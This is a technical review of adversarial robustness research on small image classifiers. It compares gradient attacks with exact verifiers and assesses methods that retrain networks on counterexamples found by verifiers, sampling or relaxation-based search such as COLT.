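Measuring how much gradient attacks miss requires exact search, because a relaxation has its own error. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, used more than 22 CPU-years of computation to find the tightest bounds that relaxing a network one layer at a time can give. These bounds are lower limits on the distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example. PGD's estimates of the same distance were 1.5 to 5 times as large. The true distance lies between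 the two, so the gap could be due to a weak attack, a loose bound or both.

### The distance to the nearest adversarial example

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used Reluplex to measure how close an attack comes to the optimum. Reluplex could handle only a very small network, so they trained one with three hidden layers of 24 neurons each, which classified 97% of MNIST images correctly. They trained a second copy with Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training. For each network, they tried to make the network classify each of ten test images as each of the nine other digits, which makes 90 attacks. They ran the experiment once with the L∞ distance, which is the largest change to any pixel (the measure behind the perturbation radius), and once with the L1 distance, which is the sum of all the changes.

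The attack was Carlini-Wagner, not PGD. It looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label, whereas PGD looks for the highest loss within a fixed radius. It uses gradient descent to minimize the size of the change plus a penalty that drops to zero once the network gives that label.

Reluplex can only decide whether an adversarial example exists within a given distance, so Carlini and colleagues found the minimum by binary search. The attack's result is an upper limit on the minimum distance, and zero is a lower limit. Each call to Reluplex tests a distance between the two. If it finds an adversarial example, the upper limit falls, and if it proves that none exists, the lower limit rises. The search stops when the limits are within 0.001 of each other. For the searches that finished, the results were:

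| Network and distance | Searches finished | Attack's average distance | True average minimum | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, L∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The last column averages the percentages for individual attacks, so it differs from the ratio of the average distances. Carlini and colleagues disregard the third row because six cases are too few. L1 searches are slower because each of the 784 pixels needs an extra ReLU to express its absolute change.

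The finished searches are a biased sample because Reluplex mostly finished where an adversarial example was close by. On the ordinary network, the attack's average L∞ distance was 0.042 for the 38 finished cases but 0.063 for all 90, which implies about 0.078 for the 52 that timed out. If we count the best distance found before each timeout, the average improvement over all 90 cases is 6.0%, which is a lower bound on the true gap.

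Some gaps were much larger than the averages. Carlini and colleagues saw many cases in which the nearest adversarial example was 30% or 40% closer than the one the attack found. For an image of a nine on the adversarially trained network, it was between 21% and 47% closer, depending on the target digit. If the attack did badly on an image for one target, it often did badly for the others too.

Gradient attacks can miss the nearest adversarial example because gradient descent finds a local minimum. In the most extreme cases, its first steps led away from the nearest example for most targets, and it settled on a more distant one. When Carlini and colleagues moved the starting point slightly from the original image towards the known nearest example, gradient descent converged to that example. Small random moves didn't help much. The attack only needed a better initial direction, but in these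 experiments that direction came from the exact search. This limits how far extra random starts, the usual low-compute way to strengthen an attack, can replace a verifier on such images.

### Whether adversarial training removes failures or hides them

If an attack finds fewer failures after adversarial training, the network may have become more robust, or its failures may just have become harder for gradient descent to reach. Exact distances can distinguish these explanations. Carlini and colleagues compared the 35 L∞ cases in which Reluplex had finished on both the network with adversarial training and the one without it. Adversarial training raised the average distance to the nearest adversarial example from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2.

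The attack alone would have led to almost the same conclusion. The average distance of the adversarial examples it found on these cases rose by a factor of about 4.3, from 0.042 to 0.18. Its average shortfall was 12% before adversarial training and 11% after, so there was no sign that training against one gradient attack had mainly taught the network to defeat such attacks. But in 7 of the 35 cases, the nearest adversarial example was closer after adversarial training, by 12.8% on average.

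The evidence so far comes from ten images and one tiny architecture. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, repeated the comparison with about 2,250 test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. They used nine small networks per dataset, some trained normally and some adversarially. For each image, they ran seven simple attacks, including PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack, and kept the closest adversarial example found. They then computed the true minimum distance with Tjeng and colleagues' verifier.

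The attacks overestimated distances by an average of 4.1% on MNIST and 2.2% on CIFAR-10. About 80% of the errors on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10 were smaller than 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can represent. The whole experiment took about 45,000 core-hours on a computing cluster. With faster settings, the attacks alone took about eight hours on a desktop computer and had almost the same average errors.

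Marro and Lombardi's smaller gaps are probably partly due to combining several attacks, since one can succeed where another gets stuck. But their averages also leave out the cases the verifier couldn't solve to optimality, which were 12% of the total on MNIST and 16% on CIFAR-10. If attacks also do worst on those cases, the true average gaps are larger.

### Failures missed within a fixed radius

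Adversarial training uses a fixed radius, so an attack that slightly overestimates the distance to the nearest adversarial example can still find most of the failures inside that radius. If the nearest adversarial example is at distance 0.05 and the attack finds one at 0.055, the error makes no difference at radius 0.1. It would matter only if the radius fell between the two distances.

Tjeng and colleagues grouped MNIST images by their exact distance to the nearest adversarial example and ran PGD from one random starting point per image. PGD almost always succeeded when the distance was small, but its success rate fell sharply as the distance approached the maximum allowed perturbation. Their explanation is that PGD succeeds only if the gradient leads from its starting point to an adversarial example, and fewer starting points are likely to do this when the nearest adversarial example is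 close to the edge of the allowed region.

The number of missed failures also grew with the radius. Tjeng and colleagues tested four networks with the same architecture, each trained on a certified bound for a different radius. The last column below is the share of vulnerable images that PGD missed, counting only images that the network classified correctly before any change:

| Radius | Error on unaltered images | Error under PGD | True error within the radius | Vulnerable images missed |
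|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 4.1% | 4.4% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.2% | 9.5% | 10.7% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.4% | 22.7% | 25.8% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.1% | 39.2% | 49.0% | 43% |

None of these networks was adversarially trained, so the results aren't direct evidence of what PGD misses on networks trained against it. But for one PGD-trained network at radius 0.1, the exact error was 9.7%, compared with 9.0% under PGD. PGD missed 12% of the vulnerable images, about the same share as in the first row.

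Tjeng and colleagues point out that these results suggest a way to make a network look robust without being robust, which is to train it so that as many of its nearest failures as possible lie just inside the radius. Zhou and colleagues deliberately hid 206 failures across 26 networks they trained to test verifiers. One of their methods was to limit how wrong the network was at each planted input, because a large error made the counterexample easier to find. The annual verification competition included a similar set of problems in 2025. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every problem has a counterexample, and some are difficult for PGD to find. These networks show that well-hidden failures can exist, but not how often ordinary training produces them.

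### How much a stronger attack can recover

A longer or better gradient attack would find some of what PGD misses. *Enhancing Gradient-based Attacks with Symbolic Intervals* (2019) describes an attack that uses sound bounds to guide the gradient search. On three adversarially trained MNIST networks, it achieved an average relative improvement of 47% over PGD. Mądry and colleagues had conjectured that PGD was close to the best possible gradient attack, but the new attack's losses from 100,000 starting points showed that PGD was not the strongest.

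A later experiment shows that very heavy attacks may leave little for exact search to find. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, attacked all 10,000 test images on each of several networks. They used two versions of PGD, each with 1,000 steps from 500 starting points, and AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. They then ran a verifier on the images for which all these attacks had failed. If the verifier couldn't prove an image robust, they tried a mixed-integer solver and their own attack on it, with a limit of one hour.

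Their attack uses branch and bound on the states of the ReLUs, and explores the most promising combinations that the verifier's bounds have not ruled out. It also uses near misses from PGD to guess which ReLU states a failure is likely to have. A mixed-integer solver then searches the much smaller problem that remains. The results for the six adversarially trained networks, at radius 0.3 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10, were:

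| Network | Failures found by gradient attacks and AutoAttack | Proved robust | Undecided | Further failures found by branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 1,576 | 8,171 | 47 | 20 |
| MNIST B | 2,271 | 6,746 | 616 | 32 |
| CIFAR-10 C | 1,664 | 4,748 | 151 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10 D | 1,643 | 4,965 | 265 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 E | 2,069 | 4,435 | 914 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10 F | 4,207 | 900 | 1,207 | 26 |

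For network A, the earlier attacks missed between 20 and 47 vulnerable images, or 1% to 3% of the total. The range is much wider for network F. Branch and bound found only 26 more failures, but if every undecided image were vulnerable, the earlier attacks would have missed 22%. The low counts in the last column may mean that few failures remained, or that the new search couldn't find them either.

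Finding the extra failures also took a long time. On network B, branch and bound found 32 failures, taking an average of 167 seconds per failure, while the mixed-integer solver found 20 and took 2,210 seconds. Zhang and colleagues recommend their attack only for images on which faster attacks have already failed.

### Whether better search trains a better network

A more accurate search doesn't necessarily produce a more robust network. In *Fast Is Better Than Free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) replaced PGD in training with a much weaker attack, which starts at a random point within the radius and takes a single large gradient step. They trained one MNIST network this way and another with 40-step PGD, both at radius 0.3, and used Tjeng and colleagues' method to compute exact robustness at radius 0.1. The network trained with the single-step attack was robust on 96.8% of test images, and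 the PGD-trained network on 96.7%.

Both figures were about one percentage point below the accuracy under a strong PGD attack (97.5% and 97.7%), so the attack results slightly overestimated the robustness of both networks, by similar amounts. If training with a 40-step attack produces no more robustness than training with a one-step attack, training with exact search seems unlikely to produce much more.

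However, the exact check used a third of the training radius, and Tjeng and colleagues' results suggest that PGD misses less at smaller radii. At the full radius of 0.3, the problem was too large for the verifier, and accuracy under PGD was 88.8% for one-step training and 89.9% for PGD training. The difference was larger on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, where seven-step PGD training reached 50.7% accuracy under attack and the best one-step variant reached 46.1%. However, the one-step variant trained in less than a fifth of the time.

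One-step training can also fail completely. When Wong and colleagues started each attack from the unaltered image instead of a random point, the CIFAR-10 network classified 85% of unaltered images correctly but none of those altered by PGD. The same happened when they made the step too large. They call this sudden fall to zero robustness during training catastrophic overfitting. It happens because the network learns to resist only the narrow range of changes that the one-step attack produces. A search can be too weak to train on, and a short run of PGD on a few training images is enough to detect the collapse.

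There is also a theoretical reason not to expect too much from perfect search. Marro and Lombardi prove that finding weights that make a ReLU network robust around even a single input is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Under a standard conjecture, this means that even a computer that could solve any NP problem in one step, and so find every counterexample immediately, would have no efficient way to choose the weights in the worst case. Ordinary training problems may be much easier.

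### How much room is left

These measurements suggest that training on examples found by a verifier would add little to the average robust accuracy of small image classifiers. Combined attacks come within a few per cent of the minimum distance in the cases researchers could check. On network A, the best-resolved of the adversarially trained networks, heavy attacks missed at most 47 failures in 10,000 images. Running more or better attacks can close part of the gap between ordinary PGD and exact search, and takes far less computation than verification.

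All of this evidence comes from finished networks and test images, so it applies only indirectly to training. None of the experiments measured what PGD misses during training, when the attack is usually short and the network is still changing. They also measured distances and counted failures, whereas adversarial training uses the input with the highest loss. Even on an image where PGD finds a failure, an exact search might find one with higher loss.

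The rare large gaps matter more when a specification has to hold without exception, because a single counterexample that PGD misses makes the specification false. For network A, the 20 failures that only the more compute-intensive search found therefore count as much as the 1,576 found earlier.

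## Retraining classifiers on examples found by a verifier

The direct way to test whether a verifier improves training is to retrain a classifier on the examples the verifier finds. Several groups have tried this, mostly on small networks. Most report gains, but they compare against weak alternatives.

### Overfitting to one search method

*Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani et al., 2016) begins with a flaw in how researchers tested robust training. They typically used an algorithm to find adversarial examples, retrained the network on them, and counted how many the same algorithm could still find. A lower count may only mean that the network has learned to resist that algorithm.

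Their own search uses linear programming. A ReLU network is linear as long as no ReLU changes state, so the search covers only the region where every ReLU keeps the state it has on the original image. A linear program finds the nearest input in that region to which the network gives its second choice of label. Because the search ignores everything outside the region, it is only a falsifier, able to find adversarial examples but not to prove that there are none. The solver starts with only the equations and adds an inequality when a provisional solution violates it, which cut the time per image from more than two minutes to about 1.5 seconds.

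They compared it with an older attack that took about as long. This attack uses L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method, to minimise a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for a chosen wrong label. Bastani and colleagues fine-tuned an MNIST network for two rounds on the examples from each search. They then used both searches to look for adversarial examples within 20 grey levels out of 255, a radius of about 0.08:

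| Network | Accuracy | Test images with a failure found by L-BFGS | Test images with a failure found by linear programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.08% | 1.32% | 7.15% |
| Fine-tuned on L-BFGS examples | 99.15% | 0.99% | 6.97% |
| Fine-tuned on linear-programming examples | 99.23% | 1.12% | 5.03% |

Fine-tuning the network on examples found by L-BFGS removed a quarter of the failures that L-BFGS could find, but linear programming still found nearly as many as before. Fine-tuning on examples found by linear programming reduced the failures found by L-BFGS by 15% and those found by linear programming by 30%.

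Each fine-tuned network did best against the search that had supplied its examples. Bastani and colleagues also tried a one-step gradient attack, but it found only one adversarial example in 10,000 test images, too few to compare the networks. The two sets of training examples also differed in severity. The linear program required the wrong label to win by 3.0, so that examples would survive rounding to whole grey levels. The L-BFGS search required only 0.15, because it found far fewer examples with a larger margin. Training on more serious errors may explain part of the advantage.

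The method did little for a 23-layer CIFAR-10 network. One round of fine-tuning reduced the share of vulnerable images from 61.5% to 59.6%, and accuracy fell from 91.3% to 90.4%. Each search took 10 to 15 seconds on an eight-core processor, so one pass over the 50,000 training images would take about six to nine days.

### Ten examples for each labelled image

Spiegelman, Amir and Katz (2025), in *On Improving Deep Active Learning with Formal Verification*, use a verifier to make each labelled image more useful for training. Active learning aims to reach high accuracy with few labels. A program chooses which unlabelled images a person should label, trains the classifier on them and then chooses again.

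After each batch of labels, Spiegelman and colleagues use Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, to search for up to ten adversarial examples around each newly labelled image. Each query excludes a small region around the examples already found. If the first pixel of an earlier example is 0.5, the next query can require that pixel to be below 0.4999 or above 0.5001. If Marabou finds nothing, they increase the radius slightly and try again. Each query is limited to 30 minutes. Every adversarial example gets the label the person gave the original image.

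For comparison, they generated up to ten examples per image with one-step gradient attacks, varying only the step size, from 0.05 to 0.1.

They tried three existing ways of choosing images. The simplest is to choose at random. BADGE picks a varied batch of images with large gradients in the network's last layer. DFAL picks images close to the boundary between two classes, using an attack to estimate the distance. The classifiers had a single hidden layer, with 32 units for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 128 for CIFAR-10. Each run had 20 rounds, with 50 new labels per round on the first two datasets and 1,000 on CIFAR-10.

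Each score below is the area under the curve of test accuracy against the number of labels, scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and averaged over five runs. It is roughly the average accuracy during a run.

| Dataset and selection | No added examples | One-step gradient examples | Verifier examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, random | 0.8079 | 0.8522 | 0.8408 |
| MNIST, BADGE | 0.8250 | 0.8708 | 0.8738 |
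| MNIST, DFAL | 0.8356 | 0.8720 | 0.8680 |
| Fashion-MNIST, random | 0.7203 | 0.7575 | 0.7640 |
| Fashion-MNIST, BADGE | 0.7294 | 0.7729 | 0.7812 |
| Fashion-MNIST, DFAL | 0.7163 | 0.7681 | 0.7626 |
| CIFAR-10, random | 0.3706 | 0.3697 | 0.3878 |
| CIFAR-10, BADGE | 0.3723 | 0.3637 | 0.3820 |
| CIFAR-10, DFAL | 0.3664 | 0.3664 | 0.3768 |

(With DFAL, one of the ten added examples always comes from DFAL's own attack.)

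On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, both kinds of adversarial example helped, and the choice between them mattered much less. One-step gradient examples raised the score by 0.036 to 0.052. Replacing these with the verifier's examples changed the score by −0.011 to +0.008, and the one-step examples did better in three of the six comparisons, two of them on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the verifier's examples raised the score by 0.010 to 0.017 across all three selection methods, while the one-step examples left it unchanged or slightly lower.

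Spiegelman and colleagues also propose their own selection method, FVAAL. It chooses the images whose label changes after the smallest one-step perturbation, then adds verifier examples. It came third on every dataset, each time behind BADGE with verifier examples and one other method.

Spiegelman and colleagues suspect that the verifier's examples help because they are more diverse. The one-step examples for an image lie along a single line, whereas a verifier can find failures in any direction. However, excluding such a small region only guarantees that the examples are distinct, and they could still be almost identical. To measure diversity, the researchers calculated distances between examples in the network's last hidden layer. With BADGE on MNIST, the average distance was 33.6 for verifier examples and 26.2 for one-step examples, and the verifier's average was higher in all nine comparisons.

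This is weak evidence for their explanation. They pooled the examples from 50 images, so nearly all the distances are between examples from different images. They also measured the distances within each set using the network trained on that set, and distances in two networks may not be on the same scale. With random selection on MNIST, the verifier's examples were more diverse by this measure (36.6 against 26.5), but the network trained on them scored lower.

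The size of the changes may matter more. With random selection and BADGE, the verifier searched within a radius of 0.01, while the one-step attack changed pixels by 0.05 to 0.1. On CIFAR-10, 0.05 is about 13/255, well above the usual 8/255, so the one-step examples may have been too distorted to be useful. This can't be the whole explanation, because with DFAL the verifier's radius was at least 0.05 and the verifier's examples still did better on CIFAR-10.

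The one-step attack is also a weak baseline. It starts from the unaltered image, and that variant produced a network with no robustness in Wong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment. The scores measure accuracy on ordinary test images, not whether either kind of example made the classifiers more robust.

### Networks whose gradients mislead

A verifier should have a clearer advantage on networks where gradient attacks work badly. Binarized networks are one example. Their weights and activations can take only two values, such as 0 and 1, which saves energy and lets them run on small devices. The activation function jumps from one value to the other and is flat everywhere else, so its true gradient is useless and training relies on a substitute. An attack that follows the substitute can move in the wrong direction. But these networks are easy to translate exactly into logical formulas, so a SAT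 solver, which looks for true and false values that satisfy a formula, can serve as the verifier.

In the master's thesis *Binarized Neural Networks*, Ronval (2023) trained binarized classifiers in a loop with the solver MiniSatCS, which was limited to 90 seconds per image. Each classifier consisted of five networks that voted on the label, and an adversarial image had to fool all five. Training started with 10,000 ordinary images, and each of twelve rounds added 500 adversarial ones. In one version, the solver generated the adversarial images from the current networks. A faster version took them from a set that Ronval had generated in advance from a single network without adversarial training.

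Ronval then ran the solver on 1,000 test images for each finished classifier. These are the shares of images for which it found an adversarial example:

| Training | MNIST, radius 0.5 | Fashion-MNIST, radius 0.5 | CIFAR-10, radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial examples | 92.0% | 93.8% | 61.3% |
| Examples prepared in advance | 86.3% | 95.5% | 72.8% |
| Examples from the current networks | 72.4% | 74.7% | 55.0% |

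Training on new examples from the current networks made the problem harder for the solver on all three datasets, while training on examples prepared in advance made it easier on two. Yet on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Ronval measured slightly higher accuracy for the classifiers trained on prepared examples when the test set was prepared in the same way. This resembles the overfitting that Bastani and colleagues found, except that here the classifier adapted to the failures of an old network.

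The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the solver did not prove any image robust. Whenever it found no adversarial example, it had timed out, and Ronval counted these timeouts as robust. At radius 0.5, many of these images must be vulnerable. Pixel values range from 0 to 1, so a change of up to 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey. The classifier can give this grey image only one label, so it can be robust for at most one of the ten classes. After the best training on MNIST, 27.6% of the images timed out, far more than the share of images in any one class.

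Ronval also tested whether retraining on images with random noise would work as well as retraining on adversarial images. Accuracy on adversarial test images levelled off at around 50% with noise, but kept rising with adversarial images. The solver's examples therefore carry information that noise doesn't, though examples from a good gradient attack adapted to binarized networks might carry it too.

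### The missing comparison with PGD

None of these three studies compares its method with PGD training that uses the same amount of computation. Bastani and colleagues come closest, since they compare their search with an attack that took about the same time per image, but it was an older attack. Spiegelman and colleagues compare verifier queries of up to 30 minutes with an attack that needs one gradient calculation. Ronval's baseline had no adversarial training.

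A fair test would give PGD the same radius and computing time as the verifier, and start it from many random points so that its examples also varied. It would then measure robustness with a search that neither method had used in training. Without such a test, the results show that examples from a verifier can improve a classifier, but not that a verifier is needed to find equally useful examples.

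### Whether an example still deserves its label

All three studies give each adversarial example the label of the image it came from. This is reasonable if the change is too small to affect what the image shows, but the uniform grey image would still be labelled "seven" if it came from a seven. In *IADA*, Liu and Liu (2021) ask a person to check the label.

Liu and Liu's verifier looks for the nearest input that the network labels differently from the original. If a person gives this input the original's label, the network has made a mistake, and the input is called a true adversary. If the person gives it another label, it is a false adversary. Both kinds are useful for training once they have the right label. A true adversary makes the network more robust, and a false one shows where the boundary between two classes should be. But training on a false adversary with the original's label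 moves the boundary to the wrong place.

Liu and Liu blame this mistake for most of the accuracy that networks usually lose in adversarial training. That seems doubtful for ordinary image classifiers, since Liu and Liu also say that false adversaries are rare close to the original images. Their method is better suited to problems where a small change to the input often changes the correct answer, such as predicting what someone is about to do from their wrist movements.

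To save labour, the program asks a person for a label only if the change exceeds a set threshold or a separate group of networks indicates that a person could interpret the example. Otherwise it gives the example the original's label and discards the example before the next search, so a wrong label has only a temporary effect. Examples labelled by a person stay in the training data and become starting points for later searches, so the data can spread well beyond the original images.

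Liu and Liu report that their method raised the average perturbation bound, their measure of robustness, by 107.4% on MNIST compared with ordinary training. Accuracy rose by 3.76% on MNIST and by 10.85% on a dataset of human movements. In a later version of the work, they used the method to predict what a person assembling LEGO pieces intended to do. After 5,000 passes through the data, accuracy was 92.0% with their method, 81.6% with ordinary training and 84.0% with a form of certified training. Ordinary training had reached 85.9% earlier and then overfitted, so the gain over its best reported result was about six percentage points.

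These gains are hard to interpret because Liu and Liu's method received labels from a person during training and the other methods did not. Labeling the same number of randomly chosen inputs, or of inputs found by PGD, would have shown how much the verifier contributed, but the later experiments include neither comparison. Liu and Liu acknowledge that their method also needs much more training time and human effort.

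### Choosing what to prove

Checking labels corrects individual examples, but the specification can also be unsuitable for an ambiguous image. *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) describes a digit that a network classifies as a seven with only 51% confidence. If the specification only requires the predicted class to stay the same, the network can fail when a small change to the image lowers this confidence to 49%, although the output has barely moved. It passes when a small change raises the confidence to 91% for no good reason.

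They compare four specifications, each of which must hold for every change within radius 0.1:

- Classification robustness: the correct class keeps the highest score.
- Strong classification robustness: the probability of the correct class stays above 0.52.
- Standard robustness: the output moves by at most 10.
- Lipschitz robustness: the output moves by at most 10 times the distance that the input moves.

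Casadio and colleagues trained small networks with a penalty for violating one of the last three, and used PGD to find the violations. They then asked Marabou to prove the specifications around 200 test images. As the training examples came from PGD, this experiment doesn't test examples found by a verifier. It tests how the property used in training affects what a verifier can prove afterwards. The columns show the property each network was trained for:

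| Dataset and property to prove | Ordinary training | Strong classification | Standard | Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, classification | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 34.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, standard | 0.5% | 1.0% | 65.8% | 100.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, Lipschitz | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs, classification | 0.5% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 4.5% |
| Traffic signs, standard | 0% | 0% | 24.0% | 97.0% |
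| Traffic signs, Lipschitz | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

After ordinary training, Marabou could prove a specification for at most 1.5% of the images, although slightly larger networks trained the same way classified 88% and 92% of test images correctly. High accuracy does almost nothing to make a network provable. Running a complete verifier on such a network in the first rounds of a loop makes little sense, because nearly every image still has a counterexample or needs a very long search.

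Training for the Lipschitz property made standard robustness much easier to prove than training for standard robustness itself did. Within radius 0.1, the Lipschitz property lets the output move by at most 10 × 0.1 = 1, a tenth of what standard robustness allows, so a network that comes close to satisfying the Lipschitz property also satisfies standard robustness. But standard robustness is a weak guarantee. On Fashion-MNIST, Marabou proved it for every image, yet could prove for only 34% of them that the network would keep predicting the correct class.

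### Searching over scenes instead of pixels

Small changes to individual pixels are also a poor model of what a camera on a car will capture. In *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) search over road scenes instead. They describe each scene with fourteen values, including the background, the number, models and positions of the cars, and the brightness and contrast. A program turns these values into a picture. Because the program places each car, every picture comes with the correct label, however different it looks from the training images.

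Dreossi and colleagues tested squeezeDet, a network that draws boxes around cars. Its precision is the share of its boxes that match a real car, and its recall is the share of real cars it detects. A picture counts as a counterexample if either falls below 75%. The researchers find counterexamples by sampling scenes, so their method can't prove none remain.

The original network learned from 1,500 pictures and had a precision and recall of about 98% on ordinary test pictures. Dreossi and colleagues then added 750 counterexamples to its training data and retrained it. For comparison, they used standard augmentation, which crops, flips and blurs existing pictures. These are the results on a separate, mixed set of counterexamples for the original network:

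| Training data | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 64.1% | 76.3% |
| With standard augmentation | 69.9% | 81.4% |
| With counterexamples from random sampling | 77.0% | 88.2% |
| With random counterexamples kept a minimum distance apart | 76.7% | 88.2% |
| With counterexamples from evenly spread samples | 79.8% | 88.3% |
| With counterexamples from cross-entropy sampling | 78.4% | 78.7% |

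Cross-entropy sampling repeatedly shifts its search towards scenes that have already produced failures. It raised precision but did little for recall. Evenly spread samples gave the best results, which Dreossi and colleagues attribute to greater diversity. The evidence for this explanation is mixed, since keeping random counterexamples a minimum distance apart didn't help. Evenly spread sampling was also slower, taking 92 seconds on average to find one counterexample, compared with 30 seconds for random sampling.

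All the counterexample methods beat standard augmentation on precision, and all but cross-entropy sampling beat it on recall. However, they added new scenes, while standard augmentation only altered existing ones. Adding 750 new scenes without checking whether the network failed on them would have separated the effect of new scenes from the effect of choosing scenes the network got wrong.

A different experiment gives better evidence that the choice of scenes matters. Dreossi and colleagues looked for features that many counterexamples shared, such as particular car models and cluttered backgrounds, and concentrated the search on them. They found 329 counterexamples in 10,000 attempts, compared with 103 for random sampling. Retraining on 250 pictures chosen this way gave a precision of 76.6% and a recall of 88.1%, almost the same as retraining on 750 random counterexamples.

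They also repeated the whole loop with random sampling. Generating the counterexamples took about 6 hours in the first round, 14 in the second and 26 in the third, and they stopped the fourth after more than 50 hours. They treat this increase as an informal sign of assurance. It is easier to interpret than the longer running times of Ronval's solver, because random sampling takes longer when failures are rarer among the sampled scenes. However, it isn't evidence about scenes that the program can't draw.

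Jain, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) replace the sampling with gradient attacks in *Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering*. Their rendering program is differentiable, so an attack can calculate how the loss changes when an object rotates or its shape shifts slightly, and adjust the scene accordingly. They adapted three pixel attacks, including versions of PGD and Carlini-Wagner. Thirty people named the objects in the resulting pictures correctly 98% of the time, so the original labels were nearly always still valid.

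Before retraining, their image classifier was right on 48% to 69% of the altered pictures, depending on the attack. They then retrained it on examples from one attack at a time and ran all three attacks on each new network. Accuracy was between 80% and 92% for every combination of training attack and test attack. This result is more encouraging than the overfitting that Bastani and colleagues found, but the test was also easier. All three attacks follow gradients through the same renderer and change the same features of the scene, so they probably find similar failures.

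## Searching for failures inside the verifier's relaxation

The retraining methods described so far all use inputs that the network could receive. Another way to combine search and proof is to look for failures anywhere inside the verifier's relaxation, including at points that no input produces, and train the network on those failures.

### Training on the point (1, 1)

The two-unit toy network has a margin of 1.5 − (h₁ + h₂). IBP's proof fails because its box includes the impossible point h₁ = h₂ = 1, where the margin is −0.5. Such a point is a latent adversarial example, a set of hidden values inside the relaxation for which the remaining layers give the wrong answer.

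Training can treat (1, 1) like any other failing example, except that it enters the network at the hidden layer. The margin is c − a₁h₁ − a₂h₂, where c starts at 1.5 and a₁ and a₂ start at 1. One gradient step of size 0.3 on the logistic loss at (1, 1) raises c to 1.69 and lowers a₁ and a₂ to 0.81, which brings the margin there to 0.06. Since (1, 1) is still the worst point in the box, IBP can now prove the network safe.

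A step of the same size at x = 1, one of the two worst real inputs, changes only c and a₁, and IBP's lower bound on the margin is then −0.27. More steps on real inputs would eventually produce a provable network too, because c can grow freely in this example. But in a real classifier, raising the score of one class makes the others harder to recognise.

The network is safe if its remaining layers give the right output for every point in the relaxation, but searching the relaxation with PGD can't prove that they do. The loss PGD finds may be lower than the true worst loss, because the search fell short, or higher, because no input produces the point it found, so it isn't a reliable bound in either direction.

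*Latent adversarial training* is a different technique with a similar name. It comes from *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019), which showed that small changes to hidden values easily fool adversarially trained networks, and fine-tuned the networks to resist them. The technique doesn't use a relaxation that covers every reachable value, so resisting all those changes would not prove that a network is robust to changes in its input.

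### A relaxation that PGD can search

*Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses* (Balunovic and Vechev, 2020) introduced training on latent adversarial examples. In its method, COLT (convex layer-wise adversarial training), a verifier tries to certify the network with a relaxation, and an adversary searches the relaxation for points that make the certification fail.

COLT's relaxation is a zonotope, which is usually tighter than IBP's box. A zonotope is the set of all points a + Ae, where a is its centre, A is a matrix and each entry of e ranges from −1 to 1. Two neurons that depend on the same input can share an entry of e, so a zonotope keeps some of the dependencies between neurons that a box loses.

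A linear layer turns one zonotope into another without any error. A ReLU whose sign is in doubt does introduce an error. If its input z lies between a negative limit l and a positive limit u, the zonotope encloses its output between two parallel lines:

u·z/(u − l) ≤ output ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)

A new entry of e covers the gap between the lines. For the toy network, where l = −1 and u = 1, this gives:

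h₁ = ¼ + ½x + ¼e₁

h₂ = ¼ − ½x + ¼e₂

When we add these, x cancels and h₁ + h₂ is at most 1, so the zonotope excludes (1, 1) and proves the original toy network safe without retraining. However, it contains other points the network cannot reach. Setting x = 0 and e₁ = e₂ = 1 gives (½, ½), and setting x = e₁ = −1 makes h₁ equal to −½, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number. If the margin were 0.4 + h₁, a point with h₁ = −½ would be a latent adversarial example, while IBP's box would prove the specification.

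PGD can search a zonotope almost as easily as a range of pixel values. It takes gradient steps on e and clips each entry to [−1, 1].

### One layer at a time

COLT trains the network in stages:

1. Train the whole network on adversarial examples that PGD finds among real inputs.
2. Freeze the first layer. For each training image, compute a zonotope around the values this layer can produce within the perturbation radius.
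3. Run PGD inside the zonotope and train the remaining layers on the points it finds.
4. Freeze the next layer, compute a new zonotope and repeat, until only the last layers remain to be trained.

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2022), in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound*, write the objective for the stage with j frozen layers as follows (in slightly different notation):

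minimise over θⱼ: average over (x, y) of { κ · [ max over z in Cⱼ(x) of L(fⱼ(z), y) + ρⱼRⱼ₊₁ ] + (1 − κ) · max over z in Cⱼ₋₁(x) of L(fⱼ₋₁(z), y) } + λ‖θⱼ‖₁

Here fⱼ is the part of the network after the frozen layers, θⱼ contains its weights, and Cⱼ(x) is the zonotope that PGD searches. The number κ rises from 0 to 1 early in each stage, so training moves gradually from the previous zonotope to the new one. In the first stage, C₀ is the set of permitted inputs, and the original image takes the place of the previous zonotope.

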